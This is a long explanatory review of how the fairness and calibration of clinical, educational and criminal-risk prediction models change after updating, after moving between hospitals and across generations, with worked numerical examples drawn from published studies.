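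The ten-year study also left out one kind of update, which was to refit the model entirely. *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the test, had included this option. In its simulations, the test generally selected refitting when the link between inputs and outcome had changed. Without refitting, none of the ten-year study's updates could repair an outcome shift that affected some patients differently from others.

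### Ten years, outcome by outcome

All three original models became less accurate and less well calibrated. They started out much more accurate for women than for men, and this gap widened in each model because accuracy fell further for men. Accuracy here mostly reflects false alarms, so the models were wrongly flagging a growing share of men.

The readmission model deteriorated most and improved most when updated. Recalibration restored its overall accuracy and calibration and brought the accuracy gap between the sexes back to nearly its 2013 size. The gaps in accuracy and calibration between Black and White patients had been generally stable because performance declined similarly for both groups. The original model's true positive rate had risen over the years, but updating lowered it to below its starting level of 69%. The updated model therefore missed more readmissions, though it also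 raised fewer false alarms.

Updating the models that predicted death kept their predicted risks calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. It also slowed the growth of the accuracy gap between men and women, but did not reverse it.

The pattern was most troubling for pneumonia. Accuracy fell for both Black and White patients, but it fell further for Black patients. In 2013, the model had been 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients, so if that estimate is correct, the steeper decline left it less accurate for them than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. It also had no detectable effect on the widening gap between women and men. Davis and colleagues say in their discussion that updating relieved some of that widening, but their statistical test found no difference between the updated and original models (p-values of 0.73 to 0.75).

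### Why the larger group steers the update

Men account for 1,580,989 of the cases and women for 158,677, a ratio of ten to one. An intercept correction makes the average predicted risk match the average outcome, so the size of the correction is roughly

correction = men's share × error for men + women's share × error for women

Suppose a readmission model comes to overestimate risk by 2 percentage points for men and remains correct for women. The average error is 0.91 × 2, or about 1.8 points, and the update lowers everyone's risk by about that much. Men's predictions are now almost right, but women's have gone from correct to 1.8 points too low. (The real correction multiplies odds, so it moves high risks by more points than low ones.)

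If instead the model overestimates risk by 2 points for women only, the average error across all patients is less than 0.2 points. The drift detector may never be triggered. If it is, the update removes less than a tenth of the error for women and introduces a small error for men. Updating the model for women alone would avoid both problems, if there were enough recent cases to calculate the update.

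The calibration results for pneumonia fit this account. Davis and colleagues measured miscalibration as the average distance between predicted risk and observed frequency. The original model's miscalibration grew for men and stayed stable for women. Updating the model then improved calibration more for men than for women, and the researchers think this is probably because the data included more men.

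### When a shrinking gap is bad news

The same results show why a hospital should not judge a model only by the gap in calibration between men and women. In 2013, the pneumonia model's average miscalibration was about 0.4 percentage points worse for women than for men, although the difference was barely distinguishable from zero. The gap narrowed as calibration for men worsened toward the level for women. Updating the model repaired its predictions for men, so in later years the updated model had a larger gap than the one left unchanged and would have looked worse by that measure alone.

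Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, found a similar case in models that predict employment from US Census data. They compared regularly updated models with unchanged ones across 29 states and ten survey waves. Updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points, but it harmed Black people by raising their false positive rate by 0.6 points. Weighting each survey record by the number of people it represents reversed the change in the gap, which grew by 0.5 points, and the rate for Black people still rose, by 1.1 points.

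Chance can also make a harmful update look better than it is. Suppose an old model has a 50% error rate in both groups, and an update raises the rate to 55% in one of them, opening a gap of 5 points. An audit of 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other will still measure an average gap of about 2 points for the old model, because differences of +2 and −2 both count as a gap of 2. For the updated model, chance rarely reverses the sign of the difference, so the measured gap averages close to the true 5 points. Ceross and Zhu calculate that the measured increase is therefore about 3 points on average instead of 5, and that averaging over more periods does not remove the error. Davis and colleagues kept the sign of each difference, which avoids this distortion.

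Small audits seldom show how updating a model affected the gap in true positive rates. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of these rates, each with 1,250 people per period over ten periods. One common method of calculating uncertainty led to a correct conclusion about the update in 78 audits, a wrong one in 3 and no conclusion in the other 1,919. Another method, applied to the same data, led to 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that updating had reduced the gap when it had not.

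### How much weight the VA results can bear

The cohort of 1.7 million included few women with pneumonia in any single quarter. The 2013 test set contained about 2,600 women, and fewer than 60 of them could have developed pneumonia, because the rate among women was below the overall rate of 2.3%. In the follow-up years, an average quarter included about 3,700 women, fewer than 40 of whom died. Trends in missed cases among women are therefore much less certain than trends in false alarms. Davis and colleagues could compare only Black and White patients because the other racial groups were too small.

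They describe the study as exploratory. Three models, two pairs of groups, two versions of each model and the nine measures they compared at launch give 108 possible trends in gaps. They did not correct for the number of comparisons but used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01, which about one of the 108 trends would pass by chance if nothing had changed. The accuracy gap between the sexes widened in all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap in the false positive rate also widened, but this adds little evidence because the two measures are nearly the same when complications are rare.

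No one used these models to make decisions. The researchers approximated some inputs whose published definitions were vague, and the College of Surgeons repeatedly updates the real calculator. The results show how fairness gaps can change in a real patient population over ten years, but they do not show that the deployed calculator became unfair or that any patient was harmed. The VA does use other risk models in care. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* covers one of them, using 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. That population changed slowly in the same direction, with women's share rising from 8.0% to 9.6%.

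### Retraining instead of recalibrating

Rebuilding a model on newer data can change how it ranks patients, which recalibration cannot. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, compared several ways of doing so for children and young adults with type 1 diabetes. Their models predicted whether a patient would have more than three episodes of severe high blood sugar in a week. The researchers divided each of four datasets into six batches by date and repeatedly trained a model on earlier patients and tested it on later ones. Averaged over the datasets, the gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points, were:

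| Groups compared | No update | Latest batch only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Older and younger | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregivers with more and less education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Higher and lower income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on all past data, or on a random sample of it, narrowed every gap and raised the AUC from about 0.60 to about 0.65. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch alone consistently made disparities worse. Their averages only partly support this. Retraining on the latest batch left larger gaps for age, education and income than the other forms of retraining did, but it gave the smallest gap of all for sex.

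The samples are very small. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 participants, so the comparison split batches of at most about 30 people into two groups. The gaps are also unsigned, so chance inflates them, as Ceross and Zhu describe. The study is more useful for showing that an update can reverse a patient's prediction, which gap measures miss. Among participants from lower-income households, 5.4% had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income households.

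In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied how far back training data should go, using records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 US community colleges between 2010 and 2021. The models predicted whether a first-year student would return the following fall. The researchers extended the training data further into the past and tested every model on the students of 2021. The longer history helped at some colleges and made little difference at others, while at others performance rose and then fell.

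They then compared four groups of students, defined by sex and by whether they belonged to an underrepresented minority. The AUC gap between groups was larger where outcome shift was more unequal, but the gap had no measurable relationship with unequal covariate shift. No single group was consistently worst off across the colleges.

A simulation by Yao and colleagues suggests how older data can worsen a shared model's predictions for one group. They let the relationship between inputs and outcome change in one group and kept it fixed in the other. As they added older data, the AUC fell for the changing group and rose slightly for the stable one, because the model's weights moved toward values that suited the stable group. A group can therefore dominate a shared model because this relationship is stable, as well as because the group is large. The evidence from the colleges is weaker because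 it is a correlation within one state, and the researchers had to estimate outcome shift by comparing the outcomes of similar students in different years.

### When the better-served group changes places

Gaps can also reverse, as they did in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Childhood Stunting in Bangladesh*. Haque and Kabir (2026) used five rounds of a national survey to predict stunting, a sign of long-term growth failure, in children under five. They built their models on the 2007, 2011 and 2014 rounds and tested them, without updating, on the 2018 and 2022 rounds. The share of stunted children in the analyzed sample fell from 40% in 2007 to 23% in 2022.

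Their subgroup comparison used TabPFN, a model pretrained for tabular data, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of affected and unaffected children whom the model classifies correctly. The model did better in urban than in rural areas on children from the earlier rounds, but better in rural areas in both 2018 and 2022. Children from the poorest and second-poorest fifths of households were among the groups with the lowest balanced accuracy in the earlier data, but the second-poorest fifth had the highest in both later rounds.

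Overall balanced accuracy fell only from 67.6% to 64.4%, but the model became much less safe because it missed many more stunted children. It caught 72.6% of them in the earlier rounds, 56.2% in 2018 and 53.1% in 2022. Out of 1,000 stunted children, it would have missed 274 at first and 469 by the end. Balanced accuracy changed little because false alarms also fell, from 37.5% of unaffected children to 24.3%.

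A change in prevalence alone would have left both rates unchanged, so it cannot explain these figures. The model was giving lower scores to both stunted and unaffected children, perhaps because living conditions had improved for both groups. Its AUC fell only from 0.73 to 0.71, so it still ranked children almost as well as before. A lower threshold could have recovered many of the missed cases, though it would also have raised more false alarms. In the VA, the original readmission model had drifted the opposite way, catching more cases and raising more false alarms.

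Balanced accuracy combines both kinds of error, so the urban and rural reversal could mean that the model missed fewer stunted children in villages or only that it raised fewer false alarms there. The reversal appeared in two separate survey rounds, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the 2022 sample contained only 448 stunted children, or about 90 per wealth group if they were evenly divided. The sample may also have shifted, because Haque and Kabir kept only children with complete records, who made up 62% of those surveyed in 2007 and 22% in 2022. The stunting rate among the children they kept in 2022 was close to the official national figure of 24%, but the urban and rural children with complete records may still have differed from the rest.

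## Medical image classifiers moved to new hospitals

The shift that affected the stunting model took years, but a hospital can cause an equally large one in a day by installing a model that another hospital built. Much of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because hospitals in several countries have released large collections of images with diagnoses and some patient details. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of classifiers on images from a Boston hospital and tested them on images from other places. Classifiers that performed better in Boston also performed better elsewhere, but those that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere.

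### Six datasets and 3,456 classifiers

The images came from the United States, Spain and Vietnam:

| Dataset | Location | Images | Aged 80 or over | No finding | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | 16.0% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 0.9% | 53.8% | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 0.9% | no data | 28.4% |
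| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 22.6% | 34.9% | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 5.1% | 41.2% | 0.7% |

Each classifier had to either detect one condition (fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart) or recognize X-rays with no finding. Yang and colleagues measured fairness by the error that could leave an ill patient without care. This error is a missed case for the three conditions and a false positive for "no finding", which means the classifier labeled an ill patient healthy.

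They compared patients by age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. For each of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, they used six training methods, 12 settings of each method and three random starting points:

4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 classifiers

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all patients. ReSample rebalances the training data so that small groups count for more, and GroupDRO focuses training on whichever group has the worst errors. DANN adds a second network that predicts the patient's group from the classifier's internal features, and trains the classifier to make those predictions less accurate. The other two methods are a variant of DANN and one that averages the classifier's weights over the course of training.

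### What an X-ray reveals about the patient

A *shortcut* is a pattern that helps a model predict the outcome in its training data but has no real clinical basis. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) gives the example of classifiers for collapsed lung that do worse on images without a chest drain. The drain is a treatment for the condition, so a classifier that relies on drains does better on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed than on those who still need a diagnosis.

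A classifier can also use age, sex and race as shortcuts, because a neural network can recognize all three from an X-ray. To measure how much demographic information a classifier encoded, Yang and colleagues froze the part that extracts features from the image, then trained a simple new model to predict the patient's group from those features. Higher accuracy meant that the features contained more demographic information, and they contained a good deal about every attribute.

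Classifiers that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger fairness gaps in Boston. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, and 0.59 for collapsed lung and sex. The gaps reached 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The correlations do not prove that the classifiers used the demographic information because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, a classifier can encode a patient's age without the information affecting the diagnosis.

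### Fair in Boston, less fair elsewhere

On new images from the same Boston hospital, ordinary classifiers for an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. Removing the shortcuts with GroupDRO or DANN could close that gap while keeping a similar AUC.

Closing the gap in error rates between groups had drawbacks that AUC does not measure. Among "no finding" classifiers, those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration, with correlations between −0.45 and −0.85 depending on the attribute. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this conflict must arise when groups differ in how often they are ill. The classifiers with smaller gaps in error rates also had lower average precision. Yang and colleagues warn that enforcing equalized odds often leads to "leveling down", which closes the gap by making results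 worse for the better-served group.

The researchers then tested the classifiers on the five outside datasets. AUC in Boston predicted AUC elsewhere well for every task, but fairness gaps in Boston predicted gaps elsewhere much less well. In five of the 16 pairs of task and attribute, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and elsewhere was negative, so the classifiers that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Another three pairs had a positive correlation below 0.5. Fairness did carry over in some cases, most clearly across age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, where the correlation was 0.98.

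The test's design may explain some of the change. Yang and colleagues merged the outside datasets for this comparison, so a gap between women and men may partly reflect differences between hospitals. They also chose a new threshold for each dataset, so a gap could change because of the threshold as well as the patients.

One of their examples runs in the opposite direction, from Stanford to Boston. An ordinary "no finding" classifier had nearly equal false positive rates at Stanford, with a gap (women minus men) of −0.1 points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 for men. The new gap is the old one plus the difference between these changes:

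−0.1 + (3.9 − 0.8) = 3.0 points

The reported gap is 3.2 points, slightly more than the sum of the published components. At the Boston hospital, the classifier wrongly labeled about 39 more of every 1,000 ill women as healthy than it had at Stanford, and about 8 more of every 1,000 ill men. The move made the classifier less safe for both women and men, and the hospital could not have predicted from the Stanford figures that women would be affected more.

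### Choosing a classifier before the move

A hospital that acquires a classifier may have no labeled images of its own patients to test it on. The developer then has to choose among candidate classifiers using data from the original site. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice. They first discarded any classifier whose AUC fell more than 5% below that of the best ordinary one. They then compared each rule's choice with the classifier that was fairest in each of 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and attribute.

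Yang and colleagues found that choosing the classifier that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller fairness gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospitals. When they compared training methods, DANN, which removes demographic information, did best.

Suppose, for example, that X-rays of women are harder to read than those of men at the home hospital, which lowers the true positive rate for women by 5 percentage points. One model has learned to recognize women and raise their scores, which makes up for the difference, while another ignores sex. At the new hospital, X-rays of both sexes are equally easy to read.

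| True positive rate | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses sex, at home | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Model that uses sex, new hospital | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| Model that ignores sex, at home | 75% | 80% | −5 points |
| Model that ignores sex, new hospital | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

A developer who looked only at the gap at the original hospital would choose the model that uses sex. That model is less fair after the move because the difference it adjusts for is absent at the new hospital. If women's X-rays were as hard to read there as at the original hospital, it would still be the fairer model. Choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital is also unreliable because the smallest of many measured gaps is often small partly by luck.

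The evidence for preferring models that encode less demographic information is weaker than the reported p-value implies. Yang and colleagues give a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the advantage of this rule over choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap. A rank test on 42 pairs of results cannot produce a value that small, so it presumably reflects the 1,000 resamples they drew from those results. The rule did better on average across these datasets, but the p-value does not measure how likely it is to work at a particular hospital. The rule also does not suit every disease. Sex affects breast cancer risk, for example, so a model that ignored it would discard useful information.

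### Newer models and the shared threshold

Yang and colleagues trained a network design from 2017, but developers now often start from an encoder, a large network already trained on many images that converts each new image into a list of numbers. They then add a small classifier for each disease. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared 13 public encoders on more than 700,000 images, most of them chest X-rays. They tested whether race gaps arise because a model ranks patients less accurately within one group, or because one group's scores tend to be higher or lower than another's relative to a common threshold.

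Results from 117 chest X-ray classifiers built for one study suggest that the decision threshold is the source of racial gaps in false positives. Each classifier had one threshold, which caught 80% of cases in a mixed set of patients. Within the Boston hospital, the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups for 107 classifiers, but AUC did not differ significantly for any. In the median classifier, the group with the most false positives had 12 more per 100 clear X-rays than the group with the fewest. At Stanford, the false positive gap was significant for 54 classifiers, with a median of 6 per 100, and again none had a significant gap in AUC.

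The group with fewer false alarms was often the one with more missed cases. Among Boston patients under 40, the median rates were:

| | Hispanic or Latino patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Clear X-rays flagged | 13% | 28% |
| X-rays with the finding flagged | 50% | 70% |

The classifiers missed half of Hispanic patients' findings, yet they would seem to favor these patients if judged only by false alarms. Lowering the threshold for this group would detect more findings and cause more false alarms. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend examining thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test whether separate thresholds would remove the gaps without harming anyone.

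They also trained 22 encoders of their own, some on equal numbers of images from each racial group and some on reports with demographic terms removed. The median race gap in false positives stayed between 9 and 10 points in both cases. An untrained encoder with random weights also gave a gap of 9 points, so what an encoder learns about race during training cannot fully explain the gap. The small classifier on top of the encoder was still trained on patient data, so it could have learned a shortcut.

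The study does not show that the models rank every group equally well. In Boston, the median AUC difference between racial groups was 0.060, but a typical test could detect only differences above about 0.082. Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly by age in 64 of the 117 classifiers, so changing thresholds would not be enough.

Lotfinia and colleagues also show that pooling patients from different hospitals can mislead an audit. When they pooled all patients, the race gap in AUC was significant for 40 classifiers, but it was significant for none within either hospital. All the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones came from Stanford, so comparing these two groups largely means comparing two hospitals with different machines and patients.

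Another study, of a newer model, casts doubt on using demographic encoding to predict fairness. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of building a disease classifier on Rad-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. Of the layer combinations they tried, the one with only the encoder's early layers contained the least information about race but had some of the largest gaps in AUC. A combination of layers from throughout the encoder contained more information about race and also had large gaps for some diseases. They conclude that developers must measure fairness directly for each task.

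This study shows that the link between encoding and unfairness in the older networks may not hold in newer ones. It does not refute the rule for choosing a classifier, because it used only Boston images and did not test how fairness changes after a classifier moves to a new hospital. It also compared AUC, which would miss the threshold gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found.

Scanning equipment can affect a model's performance more than patient demographics do. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a model for brain scans performed about equally well across age, sex and race. The main differences were between scanner manufacturers on two types of scan, and most of the training images came from Siemens machines. If a hospital with other scanners also serves a different community, these differences could lead to unequal performance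 across demographic groups.

### Why a fix for one kind of shift can fail

To choose a remedy, a hospital needs to know what has changed. Schrouff and colleagues developed a test for this and applied it to the skin model whose gap between age groups widened from about 1 point in American patients to about 13 in Colombian patients. They used a causal graph in which age and sex affect which skin condition a person has, and all three affect the image. For each variable in the graph, they reweighted the patients so that the variable's causes had the same distribution in both countries. If the variable's own distribution still differed, the move had changed it directly, not just through its causes.

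Every variable in the graph differed between the United States and Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the United States. Among patients of the same age and sex, 3 of the model's 27 categories of skin condition differed significantly in frequency between the two countries. The images also differed between countries for patients with the same condition, age and sex. For one type of skin growth in older women, the typical case included five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. Correcting for age alone, or for disease rates alone, would have left the other differences in place.

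Schrouff and colleagues demonstrated the danger with their model for predicting long intensive-care stays, which they trained on data from general units. Its accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both general and cardiac units. They then adjusted its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there fell to 0.8 points, but in the cardiac units it rose to 11.4 points and the violation of equalized odds tripled, from 0.05 to 0.16.

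The adjustment had corrected errors specific to the general units. Patients in the cardiac units differed in age, sex, other illnesses and treatment, so the same correction added errors there. Singh and colleagues' method, which leaves out inputs that might shift, could not help because it would have had to leave out every input.

Schrouff and colleagues suggest collecting data early from the hospitals where a model will be used, and running it there without affecting care before anyone relies on its predictions. Developers could also choose tasks in which unfairness does less harm, such as outlining an organ instead of diagnosing a disease. The test by Schrouff and colleagues helps with these decisions, but it can miss a real change when the sample is small, so a negative result does not prove that there was no change. In *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, an opinion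 article on exporting models to poorer countries, Tinco Aliaga, Tan and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that fairness is a property of a model and its setting together.

### Training on synthetic images

If the new hospital has no data to share, developers can try to make the training images more varied by using an image generator to produce X-rays of patients who are rare in the original data. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on about 68,000 Boston X-rays and their reports. For each report, they then generated images of patients of both sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. The resulting 565,154 images included 97,903 of Asian patients, compared with 2,452 real ones.

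Their method weakens the connection between race and disease without hiding race from the classifier. Because they generate images of every group from each report, a patient's race no longer helps much in predicting the diagnosis, and a classifier is less likely to use it as a shortcut. They kept an image only if existing models could recognize the requested sex, race and age in it, and those models identified race more accurately in the synthetic images (98%) than in real ones (95%).

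How the developer uses the synthetic images makes a difference. Moroianu and colleagues compared training on real images alone, on a mixture, and on synthetic images followed by real ones. The AUC of each classifier was:

| Test images | Real only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stanford | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| Bethesda | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
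| Alicante | 0.721 | 0.753 | about 0.78 |

The classifiers improved at hospitals whose images neither they nor the generator had been trained on, though mixing made no difference on images from Hanoi. Training on synthetic images first also reduced the gap in underdiagnosis between groups by 19.3%.

Earlier work had also found gains from simply adding synthetic images to real ones. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained X-ray classifiers on Stanford images and tested them on images from Bethesda. Synthetic images raised the average AUC on the Bethesda images by 5.2% and reduced the gap between the sexes by 44.6%. The team could measure the race gap only on the Stanford images, where it shrank by 31.7%.

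Ktena and colleagues got their most striking result with skin disease. When the training set contained at most 100 images of the less represented sex, adding synthetic images raised the true positive rate for dangerous conditions by 63.5% on Australian patients and reduced the gap between the sexes by a factor of 7.5. Here, though, the generator had been trained on unlabeled Australian images, so these patients were not an entirely new population. The researchers warn that a biased generator can make a classifier's biases worse, and that realistic images may make people overconfident in the result. They do not regard synthetic images as a substitute for collecting real ones.

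Mixing synthetic and real images can do harm when real images are scarce. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, a study of COVID-19 on chest scans, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) found that adding 40,000 synthetic images to 500 real ones made the classifier worse. Training on synthetic images first and then on 585 real ones seemed to work very well. The score for the worst-served group of patients, defined by age and sex, was 0.52, compared with 0.17 for a classifier trained on all 58,499 real images, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

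That comparison overstates how well the method works. The generator was trained on data from patients who were also in the test data, so its images could give the classifier information about them. The generator also followed instructions about age poorly. A separate model recognized the requested age group in only about a third of the images, when random guessing among the five groups would be right a fifth of the time.

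Ibrahim and colleagues also propose using synthetic images to audit groups that are too small to test reliably. The groups ranked in the same order on their synthetic test set as on a large set of real images, though the overlap in patients weakens this result too. They recommend using synthetic sets to find which groups a model serves worst, not to estimate exactly how well it serves each one.

In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that gaps between demographic groups shrank steadily as the share of synthetic training images grew. With one network, the AUC gap between the sexes fell from 0.030 with no synthetic images to 0.003 with only synthetic images, and a measure of differences between racial groups fell from 0.062 to 0.010. They did not report these gaps separately for a hospital whose images were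 not used in training, so the results give little evidence about how the gaps change when a model moves to a new hospital.

### Eye screening in India

All of these studies test models on stored images, and many use settings in which problems are likely. Audits of models in routine use can produce different results. Since 2019, clinics in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu have used a Google model called ARDA to check photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, which can cause blindness and is best treated early. The model refers patients to a specialist if it finds at least moderate disease or swelling near the center of the retina, or if it cannot read the photographs.

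Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, audited the model after it had screened about 600,000 patients. They drew about 400 photographs at random each quarter between 2019 and 2023, and three American eye specialists graded each one. The sample covered 4,537 patients at 45 sites, 38% of them from rural sites. Among readable photographs, the model detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4% of the others. It graded the four severe cases it missed as moderate, so every patient with severe disease still received a referral. With 146 severe cases in the sample, that result is compatible with a true rate of missed referrals of up to about 2%.

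The model's developers had prepared it for this population by training it on images from three Indian datasets as well as a large collection from elsewhere. They also set the threshold low, so only about half of the patients it graded as severe had severe disease. The audit may make the model look somewhat better than it is, because it left out photographs that the three specialists could not agree on. Many of the audit's authors worked for Google or its sister company Verily.

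Results from other programs are less consistent. *Effectiveness of AI-Based Tools in Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* reviews six studies from low- and middle-income countries, including one of Thailand's national program, where Google's system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases. Brant and colleagues' comparison includes an earlier Thai study in which the model caught 95.0% of such cases in a first round of screening and 90.1% in a second round of the same cohort. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports tests of several models for use in India's public health system. Their true positive rates ranged from 60% to 98%, and the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared ranged from 14% to 96%. One model's success in Tamil Nadu therefore doesn't guarantee that another model will succeed, even in the same country.

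The audit also provides less evidence about fairness than about safety, because Brant and colleagues did not report accuracy separately by age or sex. They did report that the model could not read a photograph for 32.5% of patients over 60, compared with 14.9% of younger patients, possibly because cataracts and small pupils are more common in old age. An unreadable photograph leads to a referral, so the model does not classify these patients as healthy. But older people are more likely to have to travel to a specialist without knowing whether anything is wrong, which is a greater burden for those who live far from an eye hospital.

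## Criminal risk scores across generations

It takes years to check a score that predicts whether the police will arrest a teenager before the age of 25, and by then the people in its training data belong to an earlier generation. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) trained models on Chicagoans born between 1979 and 1988 and applied them to Chicagoans born in the mid-1990s. The models greatly overestimated how many of the younger group the police would arrest. Montana and colleagues call this kind of systematic error *cohort bias*, after the term "birth cohort", which means a group of people born in the same period.

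### Two cohorts from one city

The data come from a project that began following a representative sample of Chicago's children in the mid-1990s. Montana and colleagues used data on 1,057 of them. Researchers had matched these children's names and dates of birth with Illinois arrest records up to 2020. The outcome was whether a person was arrested at least once between ages 17 and 24.

One set of models used six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's caregiver. A second set used 35 inputs, including aggression, household income and the neighborhood's rate of violent crime. The main results come from logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to get the log odds of arrest, and from the lasso, a variant that shrinks the weights to avoid fitting noise. Two other methods gave similar results.

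Both models had an AUC of 0.73 on the older cohort, as good as tools in use. On the younger cohort, the AUC fell to 0.67 for the model with six inputs and 0.71 for the model with 35.

In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) studied the same 1,057 people and found that the police arrested the younger cohort an average of 0.61 times per person between the ages of 17 and 24, compared with 1.16 times in the older cohort. About two-thirds of the difference arose because fewer people followed a path of moderate or frequent arrests. Most of the rest came from fewer drug arrests among the small group with the most arrests. The difference between the cohorts grew when Neil and colleagues adjusted for family, neighborhood and self-control, so better childhoods do not explain it.

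In *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, an essay for the magazine Vital City, Sampson (2026) describes what had changed around these children: violence was falling, fewer children were exposed to lead, and drug arrests in Chicago dropped by 90% between 1995 and 2020. According to earlier research that Montana and colleagues cite, changes in criminal behavior and in policing contributed about equally to the difference in arrests.

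### How a slope becomes an overprediction

To measure calibration, Montana and colleagues fitted a straight line through zero:

observed frequency of arrest = slope × predicted risk

A slope of 1 means that predictions match outcomes on average. The slopes were:

| | Older cohort | Younger cohort | Overprediction in younger cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six inputs, logistic regression | 0.97 | 0.53 | 89% |
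| 35 inputs, lasso | 0.99 | 0.64 | 56% |

Take the people in the younger cohort to whom the first model gives a risk of 40%. With a slope of 0.53, the police arrest about 21% of them. The prediction is 1/0.53, or 1.89, times the true figure, so it is 89% too high. (The true figure is 47% below the prediction, which is the same error measured against a larger number.)

A line fitted this way depends mostly on people with high predictions. The fit averages the ratio of outcome to prediction, and someone with a predicted risk of 40% counts 16 times as much in that average as someone with a predicted risk of 10%. The 89% therefore describes people with high predicted risk better than it does a typical young Chicagoan.

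Scores at that end of the scale are also the ones that have consequences. Suppose a city assigns a caseworker to every young person with a predicted risk of 40% or more. In the younger cohort, people at that threshold would have a true risk of only 21%. The city would have to raise the threshold to about 75% before people there had a true risk of 40%. The same problem is harder to see in a tool that only ranks people, because the tool always puts someone in the top tier. Montana and colleagues point out that the people in that tier may not be dangerous in absolute terms.

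Including criminal history reduced the error but did not remove it. When the researchers added arrests at ages 17 and 18 as an input and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the slopes in the younger cohort were 0.60 and 0.74, which correspond to overpredictions of 67% and 35%. The error also persisted among people with very low self-control and among the quarter with the highest predicted risk. Leaving out drug arrests or adding census data on the neighborhoods where the children grew up hardly changed the results.

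### Why lowering every score is not enough

An intercept correction like those in the VA study would have repaired the model if the odds of arrest had fallen by the same factor for everyone. To test whether they had, Montana and colleagues retrained the six-input model on the younger cohort and compared the coefficients. The intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70, a large drop in baseline risk. The coefficients for being male and having low self-control stayed almost the same, but three of the other eight coefficients changed at a significance level of 0.01, when chance alone would rarely produce even one such change. The outcome shift between the cohorts therefore affected some people more than others.

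The largest change was for children whose caregivers were first-generation immigrants. In the older cohort, this input lowered the predicted risk, with a coefficient of −0.50. In the younger cohort, it raised the risk, with a coefficient of +0.45. One can turn the coefficients into predicted risks for two people, one at the baseline on every input and the other a unit higher on this one:

| | Baseline | One unit higher on immigrant caregiver |
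|---|---|---|
| Model trained on older cohort | 32% | 22% |
| Same model with the new intercept | 15% | 10% |
| Model trained on younger cohort | 15% | 22% |

The new intercept corrects the first person's estimated risk exactly. But the old model's estimate for the second person was already right, and the new intercept cuts it to less than half of what it should be. Changing the slope as well could not fix both estimates, because the two people's order of risk has reversed.

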